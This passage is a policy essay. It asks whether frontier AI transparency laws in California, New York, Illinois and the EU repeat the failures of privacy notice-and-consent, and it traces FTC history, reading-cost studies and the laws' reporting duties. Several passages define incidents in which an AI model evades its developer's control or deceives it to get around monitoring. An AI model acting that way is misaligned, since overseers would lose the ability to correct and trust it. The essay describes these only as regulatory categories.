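# Will AI Transparency Laws Repeat the Failure of Privacy Notice and Consent?

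## How fair information practices became notice and consent

Notice and consent is an approach to privacy regulation that lets a company use personal data largely as it likes once it has published a notice of what it does and the person has agreed or failed to object. US regulators usually call it "notice and choice". It descends from the fair information practice principles, rules for handling personal data that a US government committee proposed in 1973 and that underlie most privacy laws today. The original principles restricted what an organisation could do with data and required it to tell people what it did. Over the next three decades, US policy toward private companies kept the disclosure requirement but dropped most of the restrictions. Most people did not read the notices, and companies asked for consent so often that many people began agreeing without thought, a habit known as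 consent fatigue.

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now make disclosure a main tool for overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more computing power than a legal threshold. Between them, they call for a safety framework (a document describing how the developer assesses and reduces severe risks), a transparency report on each new model, and reports to the authorities about critical safety incidents.

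The outlook for AI transparency laws is poor if privacy is the precedent, but that inference depends on what exactly failed in privacy, and people who have studied the record for decades disagree about that.

### The principles of 1973 and 1980

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare asked an advisory committee to study how computers were affecting records about people. Most members did not at first think the matter urgent. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, the committee concluded in its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, that computers were making it much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. It saw nothing wrong with a person trading some privacy for a service, but thought both parties should help set the terms.

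The committee proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, resting on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- A person must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- A person must be able to prevent an organisation from putting their information to a new purpose without their consent.
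- A person must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
- An organisation must make sure that its data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The ban on secret systems and the right to find out both require organisations to disclose information. The duty to keep data reliable and prevent misuse is a different kind of rule because it binds the organisation even if nobody reads the disclosures. Correction and the veto on new purposes fall between these two kinds. They restrict the organisation, but correction depends on a person noticing an error and complaining, and the veto no longer applies once the person consents.

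The detailed requirements regulated organisations' conduct more than the five principles suggest. An organisation would have to log every access to its data and every use, and delete outdated data. Every year it would have to publish a notice listing the kinds of data it held, their sources, all their uses and the name of the person responsible. Before starting or enlarging a system, it would have to give notice early enough for the people affected to comment. The committee also wanted criminal and civil penalties, court orders to stop violations, and a right for individuals to sue, alone or as a class, for damages that could include punitive damages and legal fees.

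Congress adopted part of the committee's proposal in the Privacy Act of 1974, which required federal agencies to follow a code of fair information practices (Creative Computing, 1976). According to *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the committee's work was one of the more significant influences on the law. The committee had wanted its code to cover private organisations too, but Congress left most of them out.

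The international version came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Its members wanted to protect privacy, and they feared that differing national privacy laws would obstruct the flow of data across borders, on which banking and insurance depended. The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) contain eight principles.

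| Principle | What the organisation holding the data must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect within limits, by lawful and fair means, and where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent | Limit on conduct |
| Data quality | Hold only data relevant to the purpose, and keep them accurate, complete and current as far as the purpose needs | Limit on conduct |
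| Purpose specification | State the purposes no later than the time of collection, and keep later uses compatible with them | Both |
| Use limitation | Make no other use or disclosure without the person's consent or legal authority | Limit on conduct, which consent can lift |
| Security safeguards | Protect the data with reasonable safeguards | Limit on conduct |
| Openness | Make it easy to find out what data exist, what they are for and who controls them | Duty to tell |
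| Individual participation | Answer people's requests for their own data, and correct or erase data after a successful challenge | Both |
| Accountability | Answer for compliance with the other principles | Enforcement |

These eight principles became the foundation for most national data protection laws, according to *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (2022). Only one of them, openness, is purely a duty to disclose information.

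Still, the guidelines had weaknesses that mattered later. They limit an organisation's use of data to purposes that the organisation itself states, and the principle on purposes doesn't specify how narrowly it must state them. If the person consents, the limit no longer applies. The guidelines were also a recommendation rather than a treaty. The OECD asked member countries to provide adequate sanctions but also to encourage self-regulation, and the United States relied heavily on self-regulation when commerce moved online.

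### The Federal Trade Commission's shorter list

By the mid-1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was handling online privacy. It preferred to let industry regulate itself, and its staff surveyed the results for Congress. Their report, *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), restated the inherited principles as five: notice, choice, access, security and enforcement. It presented these as the common core of earlier codes, going back to the HEW committee.

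That core contains no limit on collection and no general rule that data be relevant to a purpose. "Choice" meant giving people options about uses beyond the transaction at hand, and a company could satisfy it by offering an opt-out. The company could then go ahead unless the person objected, whereas the OECD principles barred a new use incompatible with the original purpose unless the person consented or the law authorised it.

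Landesberg and colleagues called notice the most fundamental principle. They reasoned that without it, nobody can make an informed decision about handing over data, and that choice, access and enforcement mean little to someone who does not know a company's policies. People do need to know about a use of their data before they can refuse it. But notice comes first only if individuals have to protect themselves, because a limit on collection works just as well for people who have never seen a privacy policy.

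In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members spent two weeks surveying more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that in a sample of 674 meant to reflect all US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71% gave some notice. Of 212 children's sites, 89% collected personal information and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The Commission asked Congress for a law on children's data, which Congress passed that year, and gave industry more time on everything else.

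Two years later, the numbers had improved, but the Commission had lost patience. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) surveyed a random sample of 335 busy US commercial sites and, separately, 91 of the 100 busiest.

| Share of sites in the 2000 survey | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the notice and choice standards* | 41% | 60% |
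| Met notice, choice, access and security, at least in part* | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulatory privacy programme | 8% | 45% |

*Of sites that collected personal identifying information.

The 14% and 88% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1998 sample reflected all US commercial sites, while the 2000 sample came from a list of the busiest. The comparison is fairer among the most popular sites, where disclosure rose from 71% to 100%.

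The scoring was also lenient. To earn credit for notice, a site only had to post a policy that named one type of data it collected and one use for that data, and stated whether it shared any data with others. Staff found many policies that contradicted themselves. One site stated that it did not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed business partners and sponsors among those who might receive it.

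The survey mostly recorded what sites said, because FTC staff could not see what companies did with data once they had it. Tracking by outside companies was an exception, since a browser could detect another company trying to place a cookie (a small file that identifies a returning visitor). This happened at 57% of sites in the random sample, and only 22% of those sites told visitors that it might.

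The same survey shows the list shrinking from four principles to two. Because access and security were so hard to define, the FTC also reported how many sites met notice and choice alone. It had asked a committee of forty outside members what "reasonable access" to one's own data should mean, but they could not agree and returned four options. These ranged from access to everything a company held to access only where the company used the data to grant or deny something important, such as credit.

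### A request for legislation, and its withdrawal

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission voted 3 to 2 to issue a report asking Congress to make notice, choice, access and security binding on consumer websites. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation. Thomas Leary, who agreed with the majority only in part, wrote in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that he did not think consumers were better informed just because more sites mentioned privacy. He worried that the mention alone could lead people to believe that a site protected them well. If Leary was right, a notice that nobody reads can leave consumers worse off than no notice, because it can falsely reassure them.

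Congress did not act, and in 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) acknowledged good arguments for a general online privacy law but thought it was too soon to write a workable one. He cited as evidence the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which required financial companies to send customers privacy notices. "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," he said. Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) took this as an admission that critics of the notices were right.

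Muris proposed to raise spending on privacy enforcement by half and to hold companies to the promises in their privacy policies. He counted the spread of those policies as a success for the agency, but his figures exaggerated it. He said that only 2% of all sites had some form of notice in 1998, and that virtually all of the most popular sites had it by 2000. The 2% was the share of sites in a broad sample that had a comprehensive policy, so it wasn't comparable to the 2000 figure for popular sites with any notice.

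One commissioner, Anthony (2001), objected in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself, and that consumers were unlikely to get adequate protection without a federal law that set standards for everyone.

The Commission was left with its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC had explained in 2000 that this power let it pursue a company that broke its own stated policy, but generally did not let it require a company to have a policy or follow the principles. Each company therefore wrote the standard by which the agency would judge it, and could reduce its risk of violating that standard by promising little or using vague language.

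Muris also praised the credit reporting system in his speech. The system moves very sensitive information about people without asking for their consent, and he said it would collapse if consent were required. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 protects people instead by restricting who may obtain a credit report and for what purposes, and by giving them a way to correct errors. Its restrictions are much like the limits on use that the FTC's shorter list had left out.

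Europe kept more of the original principles. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) traces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law in force since 2018, back to them. The GDPR retains purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data for new ends, and data minimisation, which limits a company to the data its purpose needs. A company must also have one of six legal grounds for processing data. Consent is only one of the six, and the person can withdraw it. On paper, then, a European company cannot make excessive collection lawful by describing it accurately in a notice. But King and Meinhardt describe another of the grounds, "legitimate interest", as giving companies the most latitude, and in practice most Europeans encounter their privacy rights as cookie banners.

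### What failed

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, judged this history more harshly. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, Cate (2006) argued that the early principles had mixed substantive and procedural rules, and that legislators in Europe and the United States had then reduced them to procedures for giving individuals control over data. He thought control was the wrong goal and wanted fewer procedures and, in their place, "substantive restrictions on data processing designed to prevent specific harms". When the Obama administration later proposed a consumer privacy bill built around individual control, he predicted in *Privacy rights violated again* that it would probably fail too. He said that more than 30 years of such laws had not protected privacy and that most people do not know what to do with the power to consent.

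Marc Rotenberg, who long led the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, is the best-known defender of the principles. His side argues that they did not fail, because US policy never applied them to business as a whole. EPIC's *Privacy Self Regulation* blamed ten years of leaving the matter to industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another advocacy group, made a similar argument when the FTC reopened the question. Its *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (2009) granted that notice, choice and security had brought some progress, but judged that they had reached their limits and urged the agency to apply the full set of principles. Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* lists the weak or incomplete use of the principles among the standard complaints against self-regulation.

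Both camps think that notice plus choice protected people poorly, and both want binding limits on what companies do. They disagree about whether individual control should be central to the design of privacy rules.

The US record cannot settle that, because the US tried only two of the eight principles, but it does give some hints. When the FTC collected nine sets of industry guidelines in 1998, Landesberg and colleagues found that all of them encouraged notice and most encouraged some choice. Most had nothing on access or security, and very few had any means of enforcement. Roughly, the more a principle would cost a company or restrict it, the fewer guidelines included it. A regulator also had reason to favour notice, because its staff could count privacy policies from a desk. So the list probably did not shrink by accident, and a fuller code might shrink in the same way, which counts in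 Cate's favour.

Telemarketing offers some evidence that individual choice can work. EPIC contrasts the FTC's later success with the industry's own opt-out list, which applied only to members of its trade association and never reached 5 million enrolments. The FTC's national do-not-call list also relied on individual choice, but one request bound telemarketers generally and the agency enforced it. People can evidently use a choice when it is simple, made only once, and enforced. On balance, the record is stronger evidence against consent given notice by notice, without enforcement, than against the principles of 1973 and 1980.

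The two diagnoses lead to different advice for AI. If Cate is right, longer or clearer safety frameworks will not help much, and legislators should focus on limiting what developers may build and release. If Rotenberg's side is right, disclosure can help as one part of a code that also contains limits and penalties, and legislators should check which of the other parts each AI law lacks.

People do not click "agree" on a safety framework as they do on a privacy notice. Its readers are likely to be regulators, researchers, journalists, auditors and watchdogs, who read such documents as part of their jobs and can act on them for others. Cate's point about ordinary people and consent therefore does not carry over directly, but his point about procedure does, because a developer could publish every required document and change nothing about how it builds models. Stephanie Nguyen, then the FTC's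 chief technologist, made a general version of this argument, using notice and choice as her example of transparency without accountability (Nguyen 2024).

### From a published document to changed conduct

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes how disclosure works as an "action cycle". A rule makes an organisation publish information, people who use that information make different choices, and the organisation notices and changes what it does to win them back. One of the book's examples is Los Angeles, where restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, so an owner with a poor grade loses customers and has a reason to clean the kitchen. A privacy policy, by contrast, reaches people when they are trying to do something else, and they can rarely compare it with a rival's.

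The cycle can be divided into five conditions. Before a disclosure changes conduct, someone has to write it, someone has to read it, a reader has to act on it, it has to be true, and someone has to enforce it. Truth and enforcement are listed separately because both have been problems in privacy regulation.

Getting privacy policies written was the easiest condition to meet, and the FTC's surveys mostly measured whether sites had them. But many sites reserved the right to change their policies at any time, so a person who had read one could not rely on it for long. Muris hoped software would read the policies for people. A system called P3P would let them state their preferences once and screen out sites that did not meet them, but it was never widely adopted.

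Acting on a privacy notice was often harder than its text implied. The FTC found sites that promised to share nothing without consent but obtained that consent through a pre-ticked box at the end of a registration form.

Checking whether a privacy notice is true requires evidence from outside the notice. FTC Chairman Timothy Muris planned to plant names in companies' customer lists so the agency would find out if a company shared them with anyone it had promised not to. Enforcement also requires an authority that can penalize companies for false statements or broken promises, and the promises must be specific enough that a breach can be identified.

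## What frontier AI transparency laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the law's yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires.

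The EU's AI Act is a much broader law, with a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Members of both parties introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to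 FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in late August one member was still pressing for a committee session to amend it. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A separate bipartisan draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

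### Who must disclose, and about which risks

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Those in California's enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed.

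A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of risk, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and still avoid most of the duties.

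The laws are mainly about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
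- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so the definition would probably not cover a model that defrauded a million people of small sums in separate conversations, or most harms to individual users.

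The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Its definition of risk is also wider than the American one, and includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
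|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations for the heaviest duties |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
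| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois bill has no separate start date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those duties should begin when the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one regulatory template, and the table supports this view.

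### The safety framework

Each state requires a large frontier developer to publish on its website a safety framework that covers ten topics. The developer must explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include the use of outside evaluators, the response to incidents, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

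A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The state laws do not define "material", and they do not require notice before a change takes effect. On a plain reading, a developer could loosen a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule, and publish the change and its justification a few weeks later.

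California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference could matter in court, because New York's attorney general would have a better argument against a framework that covered every topic only in general terms.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, and keep it secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and give the full version to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic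 risk. Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show it by other means.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers below the revenue threshold need to provide only basic information, most of which an ordinary product page would cover: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

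A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, which the leading developers were already publishing before the law required it. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. A summary need not include the tests themselves or the raw results, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that requirement by saying so.

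SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means releasing it to third parties. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, and neither does use by the company's own staff. A developer could therefore run its most capable model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it.

The penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law, but the acts themselves set no fine for this.

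Under the European code, a signatory sends the AI Office a much fuller report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Unlike the state laws, the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build products on those models, so that the businesses understand what the models can and cannot do.

### Confidential reports to the authorities

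A separate duty covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to any schedule other than every three months, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency has a similar say. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and California restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

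The duty applies to "any assessment", so what the state receives depends on what the developer chooses to assess. A developer that rarely assessed its internal use would have little to summarise, although its published framework would still have to explain how it manages the risk from that use.

Incident reports go to the same agencies, and in Illinois to the attorney general as well. The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

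- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

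Only the last of these can occur before anyone suffers harm. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

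Members of the public can also report incidents. The agencies must review what developers send them but may choose whether to review reports from the public. Incident reports, like the summaries of internal use, are exempt from public-records requests. The agencies will instead send lawmakers and governors a yearly report that combines incidents and removes names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

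Reporting deadlines under the European code depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Like the state reports, these reports go to the authorities.

### The duty to follow the framework

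SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. The attorney general does not have to prove that the failure hurt anyone, or that anyone read the framework and relied on it.

A related rule bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

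Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. Several violations could add up to more, but the laws do not specify how to count them, such as whether neglecting a safeguard for six months is one violation or many. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $300 million. However, a European regulator could not fine a company merely for departing from its own framework. It would have to show a breach of the AI Act, because following the code is only one way to comply with the Act.

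New York and Illinois also require a large developer to register by filing a statement that names its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, without new legislation. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with its disclosure duties and its own framework, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

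### Training data

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies well beyond frontier models. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post documentation of the data used to train it, if the system came out in 2022 or later. The documentation includes details such as where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The act has no penalty clause of its own.

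The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary must include, among other things, a list of the websites that supplied the most data. Breaching this duty carries the same maximum fine as breaching the Act's other duties on general-purpose models.

### How the duties differ from a privacy notice

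| Recipient | What the developer must provide | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework and transparency reports | Three states; in the EU, summaries where necessary |
| | Summary of training data | California (AB 2013), EU |
| | Summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report | Illinois |
| Regulator | Assessments of risk from internal use, in summary | Three states |
| | Incident reports | Three states, EU |
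| | Statement of ownership and contacts | New York, Illinois |
| | Full safety framework and model reports | EU (signatories of the code) |
| Auditor | Unredacted documents and other material needed for the audit | Illinois |
| User | Nothing individually; intended uses and restrictions appear in the public transparency report | Three states |
| Business building on the model | Technical documentation | EU |

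Almost nothing in the table depends on an individual's consent, so consent fatigue is mostly not a problem here. Unlike a privacy notice, a published safety framework does not give the company permission to do anything, and a user who ignores it gives up no rights.

Several of the most sensitive disclosures also go to an authority with power to act instead of to the public. A privacy policy was typically written for the general public rather than a particular reader, whereas an incident report goes to an agency that must review it. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agency acted on what it learned.

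The largest difference from privacy policies is that a large frontier developer must publish a framework, cover the required topics and follow it. The Federal Trade Commission generally could not require a company to have a privacy policy. But as with privacy policies, the company writes the standard by which the authorities will judge it.

### What the laws leave to the developer

The state laws set the topics of a safety framework and leave most of its content to the developer. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

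Each developer chooses the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, the tests that show whether a model has reached them, how hard testers try to draw out dangerous abilities, and which safeguards are enough. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but need not use any before a release. No state agency approves the framework, and the three laws forbid releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests only if the framework forbids it. A developer that set its thresholds too high for any model to reach would have trouble defending them in public, but it would be hard to show that it had broken the law.

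Developers also make the first decision about what to withhold. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The Illinois audit does little to change this, because the auditor checks compliance with the law and the framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. New York's rule-making power may matter more, but the act mentions it in connection with further reporting and publication, and the office probably could not use it to set limits on risk.

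European law gives developers less discretion than American law does. The AI Act requires them to mitigate systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories still set their own level of acceptable risk, but they must justify it to the AI Office, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes or restrict its sale. An American developer, by contrast, can raise one of its own thresholds if it finds it inconvenient, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

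## Who reads the documents

A requirement to publish changes may deter a developer from loosening its framework, but only if the developer expects somebody to read the new version. Privacy regulation relied on the public to read privacy notices, and researchers have found that people read little of them.

### Why consumers skip the notices

Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, privacy researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. For *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), they collected the policies of the 75 most popular websites. These ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a typical length of 2,514. McDonald and Cranor assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is normal for someone with a high school education.

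The number of websites was harder to estimate because Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, counted sites visited per month, not per year. McDonald and Cranor multiplied its monthly figures by twelve, then cut the result by about 30% to allow for repeat visits. That left 1,462 sites a year.

1,462 policies × 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 14,700 minutes, or about 245 hours

McDonald and Cranor rounded the time to read each policy to ten minutes and got 244 hours a year per person, with a range of 181 to 304. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match their table.) That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The national total was 54 billion hours a year, which they valued at $781 billion. All online advertising in the United States brought in about $21 billion in 2007.

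The number of sites is the least certain input, and some sites with the same owner share a policy. But even the low estimate is more than four weeks of full-time work, and it leaves out time spent comparing sites. Some policies have since become very long. Of 70 digital services that Obar (2024) examined in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, 57 had a privacy policy and terms of service that together took an hour or more to read. Cranor, who reads privacy policies for a living, told Tkacik (2017) in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* that even she does not spend 244 hours a year on them.

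The calculation gives people a good reason not to read, and few software shoppers do. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the clicks of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening the licence took almost no effort, so the researchers concluded that the obstacle was reading and understanding it.

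In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people would notice terms of service that nobody would want. They had 543 people join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms allowed it to share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

| | Privacy policy | Terms of service |
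|---|---|---|
| Time needed at normal reading speed | 29–32 minutes | 15–17 minutes |
| Average time spent | 73 seconds, among those who did not skip it | 51 seconds |
| Participants who agreed | 97% | 93% |

About three quarters of the participants skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button, and 98% missed the strange clauses. The software shoppers, who were behaving naturally, read even less, although people in an experiment have less at stake than real customers and may hurry more. *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) found a similar result, with 83.4% of participants accepting terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

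In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) wrote that shorter and clearer policies would not be enough, because participants saw any policy as a nuisance that kept them from their friends. He suggested borrowing from the tax system, where millions of people manage difficult paperwork because somebody helps them.

### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Economists had long hoped that most people would not need to read contracts. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that a seller who cannot tell which buyers read the contract has to offer everyone the terms that readers want, as long as there are enough readers to be worth keeping. In one of their examples, this required a third of buyers to be informed. Their argument became known as the "informed minority" hypothesis, and courts and scholars have used it to argue against regulating contracts.

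The software shoppers fell far short of that. In the working paper that preceded their article, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) estimated the cost to a company of adding one term in buyers' favour, a promise of maintenance and support. They found that adding it would cost more than losing every customer who read the licence, and thought this would probably remain true if readers were ten or even a hundred times as common. A company may still offer fair terms to protect its reputation, but this market had too few readers to force it to.

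Something similar may be happening with AI models that anyone can download. Their users are often programmers, who should be better than the average consumer at reading technical documentation. Yet *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's download numbers do not predict how complete its governance documentation is, and that the developer's identity predicts it better. The study relied partly on counting safety keywords, which is a crude measure, and people choose models for many reasons. Still, the study gives little sign that users reward developers who document their models well.

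Professional readers of AI disclosures can be effective even if there are few of them. A consumer who reads a contract can only refuse to buy, and the seller loses one sale. A researcher who finds a broken promise can publish the finding, and an attorney general can sue over it.

### The same sum for AI documents

Reading a year's worth of safety frameworks and transparency reports would take a specialist about as long as McDonald and Cranor estimated it would take the average American to read privacy policies. This estimate is much rougher than theirs because it is based on real document lengths but an assumed number of documents.

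Frameworks are the smaller part of the reading. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version that could be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks. It includes about ten revised versions from the first eight months of 2026, roughly half of them from Anthropic. McDonald and Cranor equated 7,669 words with about 15 pages, or around 500 words a page, which takes two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If a framework averages 30 pages, a specialist who reads all twelve twice a year would spend 24 hours a year on them.

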